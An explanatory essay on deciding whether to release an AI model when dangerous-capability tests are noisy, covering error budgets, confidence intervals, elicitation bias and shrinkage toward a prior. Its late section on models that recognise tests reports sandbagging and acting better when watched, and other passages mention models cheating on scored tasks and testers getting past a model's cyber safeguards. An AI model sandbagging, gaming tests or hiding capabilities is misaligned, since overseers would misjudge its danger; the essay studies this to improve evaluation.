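# Deciding whether to release an AI model when its capability tests are noisy

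## The release decision and the standard it is judged by

Before releasing a large AI model to the public, companies run capability evaluations, which are tests of what the model can do. Many evaluations measure useful skills such as programming. The ones that matter most for safety measure dangerous capabilities, such as how much the model would help a novice make a biological weapon. The developer uses the results to decide whether to release the model.

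The test results are imprecise because questions about laboratory work only roughly measure the ability to do it, and the same model can score differently on different days. The developer therefore has to act on a score it knows is partly wrong. Statisticians and economists have two standard pieces of advice for this situation. One is to adjust a surprising score some way toward what was expected beforehand. The other is to leave a safety margin in case the truth is worse than it looks. A developer with a noisy test has reason to do both, and it needs a way to judge how well a given combination works.

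### Release or hold

A developer deciding whether to release a trained model has a set of test results and a danger line, the capability level above which it would consider release without extra safeguards unacceptable. It can release the model as it is, or it can hold, which means either delaying the release or releasing the model only with the extra safeguards on.

Developers sometimes hold models back from release. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it does this when it needs more time to meet its safety standards, as with GPT-6.1 Astra. CNA reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, recently paused the general release of new frontier models (the most capable at the time).

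Developers have more options than releasing a model or holding it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a deployment decision as settling whether, how and under what conditions a system is released. For example, a developer can give a model first to defenders, such as the people who patch software, so that attackers stay one generation behind. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) compares this with immediate public release in a game between defenders and attackers. For each step from one model to the next, the defenders-first release did best in 80 to 95 percent of the runs, which differed in their assumptions. When the only options considered are release and hold, a defenders-first release counts as a hold.

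### If-then commitments

Most large developers have written down in advance what they must do if a test gives a dangerous result. Anthropic published the first such safety framework in September 2023, and eleven other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the testing organisation METR, compares all twelve frameworks. Nine set capability thresholds, and a slightly different group of nine state conditions for stopping a deployment. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish how they define and assess capability thresholds.

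The release decision follows a conditional rule, which a 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, gives in general form: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays deployment or further development if it needs time to add them. In the primer's main example, X is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Y requires the developer to offer the model only in settings where a determined person would reliably fail to get that advice, and to store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that cannot do both should neither deploy the model nor keep it. The commitment is attractive because it doesn't require these safeguards or delays for models that lack the capability.

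To apply a commitment of this kind, a developer has to connect a capability described in words to a numerical test score. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind define the capability level at which misuse could occur and map it to a measurable score. They argue that a model that scores low enough needs no mitigations because it lacks the ability to do the harm.

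The frameworks therefore contain two kinds of threshold, a danger line and a warning score, whose names vary by company. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two danger lines in each area of risk. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them even during development. OpenAI also sets "indicative thresholds", which are scores on automated tests that suggest a model may have reached one of these lines. An internal advisory group then decides whether the model has crossed the line or asks for deeper testing. OpenAI is now rewriting the document, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls the danger line a "critical capability level" and the warning score an "alert threshold", with a "safety buffer" between them. The buffer allows for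 the progress a model may make before the next full assessment, as well as for noise. The score at which a developer holds a release is its trigger score, and the distance from that score to the danger line is its safety margin.

An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed release in two cases: when a model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, or when they had passed a threshold and the required safeguards were in place. If-then commitments like this depend on what the model can do, but the developer only has a test score, so how far is sufficient depends on how wrong the test can be. When introducing version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2026) conceded that its preset levels had proved much more ambiguous than it expected and that some models had come close to a threshold without anyone being able to tell whether they had passed it.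 In August, OpenAI similarly announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a critical level of skill in Astra.

### The decision in symbols

Call the model's true capability θ (theta) and measure it on the same scale as the test score s. Then

s = θ + b + ε

Here b is bias, an error that stays the same however often the developer repeats the test, and ε is noise, an error that averages out to zero over repetitions. Bias often has a likely direction. OpenAI treats any single attempt at elicitation (getting a model to show its full ability) as a lower bound on what the model can do in real use, because people keep finding better tools and techniques. This means OpenAI expects b to be negative.

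Before the test, the developer also knows how earlier models performed and how much computing power went into this one. It expresses that knowledge as a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible value of θ. After the test, it uses the score to update the prior to a posterior.

The last element of the decision is a loss for each pairing of action and truth. Releasing a model is correct if its θ is at or below the danger line D, and holding it is correct if its θ is above D. Holding a model at or below the line is a needless hold, which leaves people without a useful system or with one that refuses some legitimate requests. Releasing a model above the line is an unsafe release, which can do far more harm. OpenAI defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars, and its main risk categories cover only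 immediate or irreversible harms.

This set-up simplifies the decision in at least two ways. It assigns the same loss to releasing a model just over the threshold as to releasing one far beyond it, and it treats D as a known number. In practice, D is first expressed as a phrase like "meaningful counterfactual assistance", and its value can change with outside conditions. Google, for example, considers what other publicly available models can already do when it judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Because the loss depends only on whether θ exceeds D, uncertainty about D harms the decision as much as uncertainty about θ, but repeating the same test does not reduce uncertainty about D.

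### Full-information welfare

Suppose someone knew θ before acting. That person would release every model below the line, hold every model above it and never make a mistake. The result they could expect, averaged over all the values θ might take, is full-information welfare. The welfare loss of any other way of deciding is the amount by which it falls short:

welfare loss = (expected welfare when the decider knows θ) − (expected welfare under the rule)

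With the four pairings above, this comes to

(cost of a needless hold) × P(hold and θ ≤ D) + (cost of an unsafe release) × P(release and θ > D)

where P stands for probability.

Economists use the same measure to compare ways of turning experiments into policy advice. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (Opocher, 2026) reviews this literature, which goes back to the statisticians Abraham Wald and Leonard Savage around 1950. Charles Manski revived it in 2004. Economists call the fully informed decider the "oracle" and the average shortfall from the oracle's result "regret". Their experiments usually involve many people, whereas an AI developer has one model and perhaps a handful of scores, but the same structure applies.

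No developer can follow the oracle's rule, because it depends on θ, which the developer does not know and is running the test to estimate. A usable rule takes the test score and returns an action. As long as the test is noisy, even the best usable rule will usually have a loss above zero.

The oracle sets the zero point for welfare loss. When a developer withholds a dangerous model, it gives up the income and the public gives up the benefits, so welfare may be low. The welfare loss is still zero because no better action existed. The measure counts only the loss from choosing wrongly, not the bad luck of having built a dangerous model. It also shows how much could still be gained from better tests.

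The losses at different values of θ still have to be combined. A Bayesian averages them, using the prior as weights. Someone who distrusts every prior can instead use the minimax approach, which chooses the rule whose worst-case loss is smallest. Most of the theory in Opocher's review adopts this approach. A known weakness, which he acknowledges, is that the worst case is sometimes a state of the world that nobody finds plausible. The formula above uses the Bayesian average because shrinkage needs a prior.

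### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. Capability, θ, runs from 0 to 100. The developer's prior is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 50 and standard deviation 10, so there is about a two-thirds chance that θ is between 40 and 60. The test is unbiased, and its noise is also normally distributed with standard deviation 10. The danger line is 70, and the model scores 62.

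| | True capability 70 or below | True capability above 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 0 | 99 |
| Hold | 1 | 0 |

The entries are welfare losses, in units of one needless hold. An unsafe release is 99 times as bad.

The danger line lies two standard deviations above the prior mean, so before any test, the chance that the model is over the line is about 2.3 percent. The score of 62 is higher than the developer expected and 8 points below the line, a gap smaller than the test's typical error.

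### Good decisions and good outcomes

Suppose one developer tests its model thoroughly, gets a score of 40 and releases it, but the model turns out to be over the capability threshold. A second developer releases its model without testing it, and nothing goes wrong. The second developer got the better result, but only by luck, while the first used the information it could get and ran into a rare error.

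Welfare loss averages over all the scores the test might have produced, so it measures the quality of the decision rule rather than the outcome of a single decision. Opocher makes the same point about research designs, where a method with a guarantee of low regret can still produce a bad recommendation.

This matters more than usual for AI releases because outcomes carry little information. Under the example's prior, if a developer released every model untested, about 43 in 44 releases would still be harmless. A run of harmless releases therefore does little to distinguish a careful developer from a reckless one. A needless hold is also hard to recognise, because nobody sees what the model would have done in public.

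### Five candidate rules

- Under the raw-score rule, the developer takes the score as the true capability and releases whenever it is below the danger line.
- Under shrinkage, it first moves the score toward the prior mean, further the noisier the test, and compares that estimate with the line.
- Shrinkage with precaution starts from the same estimate, but the developer holds even when the estimate is some way below the line, because an unsafe release costs more than a needless hold.
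- A developer that always holds ignores the test and never releases without the stronger safeguards.
- A developer that always releases ignores it as well.

The last two are easy to score in advance. Always holding is a mistake when the model is below the line, which has a 97.7 percent chance. Each such mistake carries a loss of 1, so the expected loss is 0.98. Always releasing is a mistake only 2.3 percent of the time, but each mistake carries a loss of 99, so the expected loss is 2.25. With no test, the developer in the example should therefore hold, even though it thinks the model is very probably safe. A perfect test would reduce the loss to zero, so it would be worth 0.98, slightly less than the loss from one needless hold. A noisy test is worth less, and a rule that uses it must bring the expected loss below 0.98 to improve on always holding.

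At a score of 62, the two corrections conflict. Shrinkage lowers the estimate toward the 50 that the developer expected, which makes release look safer than the raw score does. Precaution counts against release, because there is still a small chance that the true capability is above 70, which carries a loss of 99.

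## Measuring how far the test can be wrong

In the example, the developer's model scored 62 on a test with an assumed typical error of 10. A real developer has to work out this figure by listing what can go wrong in the test and estimating how much error each problem causes. It also has to sort the errors into noise and bias, because repeating a test reduces only the noise.

| Source of error | Noise or bias | Usual effect on the score |
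|---|---|---|
| Few tasks or runs | Noise | Either way |
| Grading errors and faulty tasks | Mostly bias | Too high with a lenient grader, too low with unsolvable tasks |
| Weak elicitation or a small computing budget | Bias | Too low |
| Early version of the model or short testing time | Bias | Usually too low |
| Gap between the test and the harm | Bias | Either way |
| A model that recognises the test | Bias | Too low, if it underperforms on purpose |

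### Few tasks and few runs

Most capability scores are pass rates. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks in a test as a random draw from a much larger set that the tester could have used. If a model passes a share p of n independent tasks, the standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one, is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

If a model passes 60 of 100 tasks, its pass rate has a standard error of about 4.9 percentage points. A 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so here it runs from about 50 to 70 percent. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many tasks.

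Many tests contain groups of related tasks, such as several questions about one passage of text. A model that misunderstands the passage tends to miss all of them, so the tasks are not independent. Miller corrects for this with the clustered standard error:

SE(clustered) = √( SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) )

Here sᵢ is the score on task i, s̄ is the average score, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different tasks from the same group. If the model tends to pass or fail the tasks in a group together, the sum is positive and the standard error grows. If it always does, each group counts as a single task. With Anthropic's models, Miller found that the corrected standard error was about three times the simple one on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, but only 1.1 times the simple one on RACE-H, another reading test.

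Running each task several times helps up to a point. Miller splits the variance of the score (the square of its standard error) into two parts:

variance = (V_tasks + V_runs / K) / n

V_tasks measures how much the model's true pass rate varies from task to task, V_runs measures how much its results vary when it repeats the same task, and K is the number of runs per task. If true pass rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, V_tasks is 1/12 and V_runs is 1/6. Compared with one run per task, two runs then cut the variance of the score by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds. The remaining third comes from which tasks the tester happened to pick. This error is noise if every test uses fresh tasks, but it becomes a bias if the developer reuses the same tasks, because it then repeats in every test.

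Miller advises against making the runs agree by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are. In his true-or-false example, at a temperature of zero the model either always passes or always fails each task. This triples V_tasks to 1/4 and leaves no variation between runs to average out. In a second example, lowering the temperature also biases the result, moving the expected score from 2/3 to 3/4.

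These calculations are decades old, but many published AI results still leave them out. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for doing them, a model's score can differ between two runs by more than the reported gap between two different models.

### Ten attempts at a simulated network

Tests of dangerous capabilities are often run only a few times because each run is long and expensive. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. A model has to complete 32 steps to take over the network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had finished it before. In May, AISI's *How fast is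 autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported 6 of 10 for a newer checkpoint, a version of a model saved at one stage of its development.

The simple formula works badly with ten runs. For 3 successes it gives an interval of about 2 to 58 percent, and for no successes it gives a standard error of zero, wrongly implying that the model could never succeed. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval includes every true success rate that could plausibly have produced the result. For 3 successes it runs from about 7 percent, the rate at which a model would have a 2.5 percent chance of 3 or more successes, to about 65 percent, the rate at which it would have a 2.5 percent chance of 3 or fewer. For 6 successes it runs from about 26 to 88 percent.

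Fisher's exact test compares the two checkpoints by computing how often a random division of the twenty runs into two groups of ten would split the nine successes at least as unevenly as 3 and 6. The probability is about 0.37, so the runs are compatible with two equally capable checkpoints. AISI would need about 42 runs of each checkpoint to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real rise in the success rate from 30 to 60 percent at the usual 5 percent significance level.

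The newer checkpoint is probably stronger, but other tests provide better evidence of that. It also finished AISI's second simulated network, Cooling Tower, which the older checkpoint could not. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and placed the version that Anthropic gave its partners in April well above an early version.

AISI also counts partial progress, and the older checkpoint completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. Counting steps uses more of the information in each run, but it can make the result look far too precise. The steps form a chain, so a model that gets stuck halfway misses everything after that. Ten runs of 32 steps give 320 results, and treating them as independent gives a standard error of 2.6 percentage points. If all the steps in a run passed or failed together, there would be only ten independent results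 and the standard error would be 14.7 points. The right figure lies between the two.

Published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the same network also disagree. OpenAI's system card, the technical report that accompanies a release, states that the model succeeded in 1 of AISI's 10 attempts, as does the card's web version. AISI's May post gives 3 of 10. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites the system card for 2 of 10, which doesn't match the card. OpenAI and AISI both describe a limit of 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt. But OpenAI supplied two checkpoints, one representative of the launch version and one that refused fewer requests, and neither organisation states which one produced which result. The set-ups may therefore have differed, though chance alone could explain the gap between 1 of 10 and 3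 of 10 (Fisher's test, p ≈ 0.58).

Ten failures in a row are also weak evidence of a low success rate. Anterola and colleagues list a success rate below 5 percent for several models that never finished the network in 10 or 15 attempts. At 95 percent confidence, ten failures rule out only rates above about 26 percent. Ruling out rates above 5 percent would take 59 failures in a row. Anterola and colleagues do recommend fixing the number of attempts and the token limit in advance and publishing the confidence interval with the result.

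A test can have few tasks as well as few runs. On OpenAI's set of 15 simulated networks, GPT-5.4 scored 73 percent and the older GPT-5.3-Codex scored 80 percent, a difference of one network. OpenAI counts a network as passed if the model succeeds at least once in 16 trials, so a model that succeeds in 5 percent of trials on a network would pass it more often than not.

For more complicated scores, testers can use a bootstrap. They redraw tasks and runs at random from the results they already have, recompute the score each time and see how much it varies. AISI did this 1,000 times to put error bands on its estimates of how long a cyber task each model can complete. The bands are wide for the best models because only six of its tasks take a human expert eight hours or more. Testers can instead use a hierarchical Bayesian model, which assumes that the pass rates on different tasks come from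 a common distribution and estimates that distribution along with each rate. Results on other tasks then help estimate the pass rate on a task with few runs. This pulls extreme results toward the average, a form of shrinkage.

### Grading errors and faulty tasks

Suppose a grader wrongly fails a share m of successful attempts and wrongly passes a share f of unsuccessful ones. If the true pass rate is p, then

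measured pass rate = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

Suppose a grader marks 10 percent of successful attempts as failures (m) and 5 percent of failed attempts as successes (f). A model with a true success rate of 10 percent then scores 13.5 percent, and one with a true rate of 80 percent scores 73 percent, so the grader overstates the weak model's ability and understates the strong model's. The developer can estimate m and f by having experts regrade a random sample of attempts, then estimate the true rate as (measured rate − f) / (1 − m − f).

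Faulty tasks lower the highest score a model can reach. Epoch AI found that about 5 percent of the software flaws in CyberGym, a benchmark in which models have to crash programs, had descriptions too vague to identify the right flaw, so it treats 95 percent as the highest possible score. For ExploitGym, a harder benchmark, its makers estimated that only 60 to 70 percent of the flaws can be exploited in the way the test requires. A model that exploits half of all the flaws has therefore exploited about three-quarters of the ones it could. Differences between models are also harder to see when scores are near the maximum. Many of the benchmarks that people first used to compare GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview were close to saturated, so they barely showed the gap between the two models.

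The rule for what counts as a success can affect a result more than mistakes in applying it. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It runs the model on tasks of many lengths, fits a curve of success rate against human time and finds where the curve crosses 50 percent. In June 2026, its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. METR said these figures were not robust.

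The highest of these estimates is more than 20 times the lowest. Which one to use depends on the purpose of the test, and running the model more often would not settle that. A trick that works only against the scoring program is of no use to an attacker, but a trick that involves finding an unguarded way into a system may be the very ability the developer is worried about.

The statistical analysis of test results can also add bias. In March 2026, METR corrected its statistical modelling, and its estimates for recent AI models fell by up to 20 percent. The uncorrected method had consistently inflated those estimates, so repeating the tests would have reproduced the error.

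### Weak elicitation and small computing budgets

A model that completes a task can do it under those conditions, but one that fails may lack the ability or may have had a bad prompt, missing tools or too little computing power. Most failures of elicitation therefore make a model look less capable than it is. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, conclude that tests can give a lower bound on ability but never an upper one. They describe a benchmark in which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 percent of the software flaws of one type. With better tools, it exploited 71 percent at the first attempt and all of them with several attempts.

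The effect of computing budget is easier to study because a tester can vary it. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran up to 12 models on seven benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and cybersecurity. They allowed between ten and a thousand times the usual number of tokens, let the models summarise earlier work when they ran out of space and let them submit answers repeatedly. Scores on several benchmarks kept rising well past the usual budgets, and newer models usually reached higher scores at the large budgets. A test with a fixed budget can therefore underestimate newer models by more than older ones, which leads a developer comparing them to underestimate progress.

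Testers sometimes accept this bias on purpose. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task when it measures trends in cyber skills. Without the limit, the best models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate how long a task has to be for them to fail. The limit makes models comparable over time but understates what each can do. On its simulated networks, AISI allows 100 million tokens, and scores were still rising at that point.

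To estimate the bias, a developer can run the model at several token budgets and plot success against budget. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, the score is a lower bound on the model's capability. If the curve has flattened, the model may have reached its limit, but McFadyen and colleagues caution that time limits or caps on the number of turns can also flatten a curve. The bias from prompts and tools is harder to estimate, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether they are the best possible. The developer can look at how much scores for its older models rose after release, as outsiders found better techniques, and assume a similar gain for the new one. The developer needs to guard against its own interests when making this estimate, since weak elicitation makes release easier to justify.

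Some tests make a task easier than it would be in real life. In one of their two set-ups, McFadyen and colleagues told the model whether each answer was correct, which an attacker may be unable to do. The number of attempts also affects the score. GPT-5.5 passed 67 percent of AISI's expert-level cyber tasks when it had one try, and 90 percent when one success in five was enough. Which figure is closer to the real danger depends on whether an attacker can try repeatedly without getting caught.

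Repeating the test does not remove a bias of this kind. If a test has bias b and noise with standard deviation σ, and the developer averages n independent repeats, the typical error (the root of the average squared error) is

√(b² + σ²/n)

If a test has a bias of −5 points and noise of 10 points, the typical error is 11.2 points after one test, 7.1 after four and 5.1 after a hundred, and it never falls below 5. The interval calculated from the noise, however, keeps narrowing with each repeat. After a hundred repeats it is about 4 points wide and centred about 5 points too low, so it almost certainly excludes the true score.

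### Early checkpoints and short testing time

Outside testers often receive a model before the developer has finished it. Further training usually makes the model more capable, so the early score tends to be too low for the version people will use. Epoch AI traces part of the public argument about Mythos Preview to this problem. Some evaluators had tested an early checkpoint, which was about as good at cyber tasks as GPT-5.5, and sceptics used those results to dismiss claims about the stronger version.

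The bias can also go the other way. If late safety training teaches a model to refuse more requests, the final version scores lower than the early one even though it has the same knowledge. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI therefore gave government testers an extra checkpoint that refused less. SecureBio tested the model's biological knowledge on checkpoints that differed slightly from the released model, and planned to repeat its tests on the final version.

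A developer can estimate the difference between two checkpoints by running both on the same tasks. Miller recommends comparing their scores task by task, because both checkpoints tend to do worse on the same tasks and that shared difficulty cancels out. If the two sets of scores have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, this halves the variance of the difference.

Short testing time makes results less accurate mainly by limiting elicitation. AISI needed six hours of expert work to find one technique that got past GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards on every malicious request OpenAI supplied. A team with less time might have reported that the safeguards held.

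### The gap between the test and the harm

Even a perfectly measured score may reflect the wrong ability. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a test where a model must find a flaw in a piece of code. If the task was in its training data, the model may remember the solution, and the score then overstates its ability to find new flaws. If the model can search the internet, it may find someone else's description of the flaw. Cutting off the internet prevents that but makes the test less realistic, since real attackers have internet access. The paper recommends starting from the decision the test is meant to inform, working out which ability would make the critical difference to an attacker, and testing that ability.

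AISI's simulated networks have gaps of this type. Nobody defends them, models aren't penalized for setting off alarms, and the attack starts with the intruder already inside, so success there overstates what a model could do against a well-defended company. Written biology tests have a larger gap. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* reported that in 2024 OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75 percent on correcting laboratory instructions, close to the 79 percent scored by human experts with internet access. But a model that can correct written instructions may not be much help to a beginner in a laboratory.

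The developer can't estimate this bias from the test scores alone and needs a study that measures something closer to the harm. Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work with either AI help or ordinary internet access. About four people (5.2 percent) in the AI group completed the whole series of tasks, compared with about five (6.6 percent) in the other group. The researchers also combined the results of the separate tasks in a Bayesian model and estimated that AI help multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by 1.4, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

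The two results point in opposite directions because they describe different outcomes, and both are very uncertain. The interval includes both AI help that makes a novice a quarter less likely to succeed and help that makes success two and a half times as likely. The trial is closer to the harm than a written test is, because the participants had to do the work by hand. But it is much noisier, because people are expensive to recruit and so few of them finished. It also used models from mid-2025, so it probably understates the help that current ones give. Both kinds of test are worth having, because a realistic test with a wide interval gives a developer some idea of how far to trust a cheap, precise test with a large unknown bias.

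### Models that recognise a test

Models can sometimes tell when they are being tested. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, examined a checkpoint of GPT-5.5 before release. In 22.1 percent of samples, the model wrote something that showed at least moderate awareness that it was in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended. Earlier checkpoints of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3 Codex did so in 17.3 and 11.7 percent of samples.

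A capability score will be too low if the model underperforms on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a developer could choose security measures that are too weak if its model has hidden hacking skills. In tests of behaviour, a model may act better when it knows it is being tested. Both effects make the model look safer than it is, and the bias may be largest for the most capable models, because they are better able to notice a test.

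Apollo found no sandbagging by GPT-5.5 on a set of tasks where every earlier OpenAI model it had examined sandbagged. The model may have no tendency to sandbag, or it may have recognised what the test was looking for. On another of Apollo's tests, it showed awareness of the test in 52 percent of the samples that gave it a reason to underperform and in none of the samples that didn't.

A developer can compare scores between samples with and without signs that the model recognised the test. This only catches recognition that the model puts into words, and the two groups of samples may differ in other ways. The developer therefore has to use judgement to estimate a fairly wide range for this bias.

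### Adding the errors together

Independent errors partly cancel, so their variances add:

σ² = σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …

The invented test has noise with a standard deviation of 10 points. That could consist of 8 points from the choice of tasks, 4 from variation between runs, 4 from differences between graders and 2 from small changes in the test software. The squares are 64, 16, 16 and 4, which add to 100, and the square root of 100 is 10. Running every task four times as often would halve the variation between runs but reduce the total only to 9.4. Using four times as many tasks would halve the errors from both task choice and variation between runs, reducing the total to 6.3. The developer gains most by reducing the largest error, which it can identify only by estimating the errors separately.

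The rule fails for errors with a common cause. If a developer tests its model on two sets of tasks with the same poor tools, both scores will be too low, and averaging them won't correct the error.

Biases add with their signs, so a lenient grader can offset weak elicitation. An uncertain bias also contributes to the spread. Suppose the developer comes to believe that weak elicitation lowered the score by about 5 points, with a standard deviation of 3. It should then read the 62 as 67 and add 9 to the variance, which raises the standard deviation from 10 to 10.4. With the danger line at 70, the 5-point correction matters much more than the wider spread. (The running example keeps its unbiased test.)

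### Writing down an error budget

An error budget lists each source of error with its size and direction. A developer can draw one up in seven steps.

1. State what the score is meant to measure: which ability, in which version of the model, for what kind of user and with how much computing power.
2. Calculate the noise from tasks and runs, with clustered standard errors for related tasks and exact intervals for small numbers of runs.
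3. Regrade a random sample, correct for unsolvable tasks and give the score under each reasonable definition of success.
4. Rerun part of the test with larger budgets and better tools. If the score is still rising, mark it as a lower bound and estimate how much further it could go.
5. Run the final model on some of the tasks that testers gave to the early checkpoint, and record the difference.
6. Ask people who know the threat for a range for the remaining biases, including the gap between test and harm and any deliberate underperformance. Leaving one of these blank has the same effect as entering zero.
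7. Add the variances of the independent errors, add the biases with their signs and report the two totals separately.

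## Combining the score with what was expected

In the running example, the test's noise has a standard deviation of 10, so a score of 62 could easily come from a model whose true capability is 52 or 72. Before the test, the developer expected a capability of about 50. Shrinkage combines the score with that expectation and gives more weight to whichever is more precise.

### The shrinkage formula

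Suppose the prior is a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation τ (tau), and the noise is normal with standard deviation σ. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior density of each capability level θ by the probability density of seeing the score s at that level:

p(θ | s) ∝ exp(−(θ − m)² / 2τ²) × exp(−(s − θ)² / 2σ²)

The sum of the two exponents is a quadratic in θ, so the posterior is also normal. Completing the square gives

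posterior mean = m + λ(s − m)

posterior variance = (1 − λ)τ²

λ = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

The weight λ (lambda) is the fraction of the surprise, s − m, by which the developer should move their estimate from m toward s. Scores vary across models with variance τ² + σ², where τ² comes from real differences between models and σ² comes from noise in the test. λ is the share of that variance that comes from real differences.

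In the example both variances are 100, so λ is 0.5 and the developer should move its estimate by half of the 12-point surprise, to 56. The standard deviation of that estimate is √50, or 7.1. The danger line of 70 is 1.98 standard deviations above the estimate, so there is a 2.4 percent chance that the model is over the line.

Before the test the chance was 2.3 percent, so a score well above expectations barely changed it. The estimate moved 6 points closer to the line, but its uncertainty fell from 10 to 7.1, and the two effects nearly cancel. Any score below about 61.7 would have lowered the chance.

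The same score of 62 leads to quite different conclusions under other assumptions:

| Prior mean | Prior standard deviation | Noise | λ | Estimate | Posterior standard deviation | Chance above 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 10 | 0.50 | 56.0 | 7.1 | 2.4% |
| 50 | 10 | 5 | 0.80 | 59.6 | 4.5 | 1.0% |
| 50 | 10 | 20 | 0.20 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 2.5% |
| 50 | 15 | 10 | 0.69 | 58.3 | 8.3 | 8.0% |
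| 65 | 10 | 10 | 0.50 | 63.5 | 7.1 | 17.9% |
| No prior | – | 10 | 1.00 | 62.0 | 10.0 | 21.2% |

Halving the noise raises the estimate from 56 to 59.6 but cuts the chance that the model is dangerous to 1 percent, because the true capability is then less likely to be far above the estimate. A developer therefore can't judge the risk of a release from the estimate alone.

If the prior is right, shrinkage makes the estimate more accurate on average. Here it reduces the average squared error from 100 (σ²) for the raw score to 50. The formula corrects only for noise, so the developer should first subtract any known bias from the score. Kovner (2025), in *Data Measurement and Monetary Policy*, similarly advises central banks that if they know measured unemployment is 0.2 percentage points too high, they can subtract 0.2.

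### When a noisier test should move the estimate less

With normal distributions, more noise always means a smaller λ. Vaeth (2026), in *Imprecision Attenuates Updating*, examines when this holds for other distributions. He calls one test more precise than another if the ratio of its noise density to the other's never rises as the error gets larger. He proves that the less precise test leaves the estimate further from the score, whatever the score is, if the noise is symmetric around zero and the prior is symmetric and log-concave, meaning that the logarithm of its density never curves upward. Normal, logistic and uniform priors all qualify.

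With other priors, a noisier test can leave the estimate closer to the score. In Vaeth's counterexample, the prior has a low plateau from −9 to 11 with a triangular peak in the middle, at 1, and the score is 0. If the noise is uniform between −1 and 1, the posterior mean is 2/15, or about 0.13. If it is uniform between −5 and 5, the posterior mean is 1/11, or about 0.09. With the precise test, only values near the score remain possible, and there the prior slopes up toward its peak. The noisy test averages over a wide stretch of plateau, so the peak affects the estimate less. A developer could have a prior of this shape if most models follow the trend closely but an occasional one could land almost anywhere.

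Chambers and Healy showed in 2012 that when measurement errors are not symmetric, the posterior mean can fall outside the range between the score and the prior mean. This matters for capability tests because failed elicitation can make scores much too low, without equally large errors in the other direction.

Tests that occasionally break cause a different problem. Vaeth cites a 1973 result by Dawid that an extreme reading should leave the estimate close to where it started when large errors are common enough relative to the prior. Suppose one test in twenty breaks, which raises its noise from 10 points to 40. A score of 80 then gives an estimate of 63.5, but a score of 100 gives only 57, because a broken test is a more likely explanation than a model five standard deviations above expectations.

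The estimate of 57 after a score of 100 shouldn't reassure the developer much, because the posterior still puts the chance of a capability above 70 at 17 percent. After a score of 62, the estimate is almost the same but the chance is 2.4 percent. The posterior after a score of 100 covers two possibilities, that the test broke or that it worked and the model is very capable, so it makes sense to find out whether the test broke.

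### Where the prior comes from

The most obvious source for the prior is the developer's own earlier models. If the last four had estimated capabilities of 26, 32, 38 and 44, extending the trend gives 50 for the next one. The prior's standard deviation should cover both the scatter of true capabilities around the trend and the chance that the trend changes.

Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train the model, can improve the forecast when the new model is a bigger step than usual. Results on related benchmarks can also improve it. Suppose capability varies across models with a standard deviation of 16.7, and a benchmark that is easy to run has a correlation of 0.8 with capability. Once the benchmark result is known, 1 − 0.8², or 36 percent, of the variance remains, so the standard deviation falls to 10.

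These sources may share errors with the test. If the developer tested this model and its earlier ones with the same weak tools, and every score came out 5 points too low, then the prior mean is also 5 points too low, and so is the estimate, whatever the value of λ. A related benchmark with the same problem is less informative than you would expect from its correlation with the main test.

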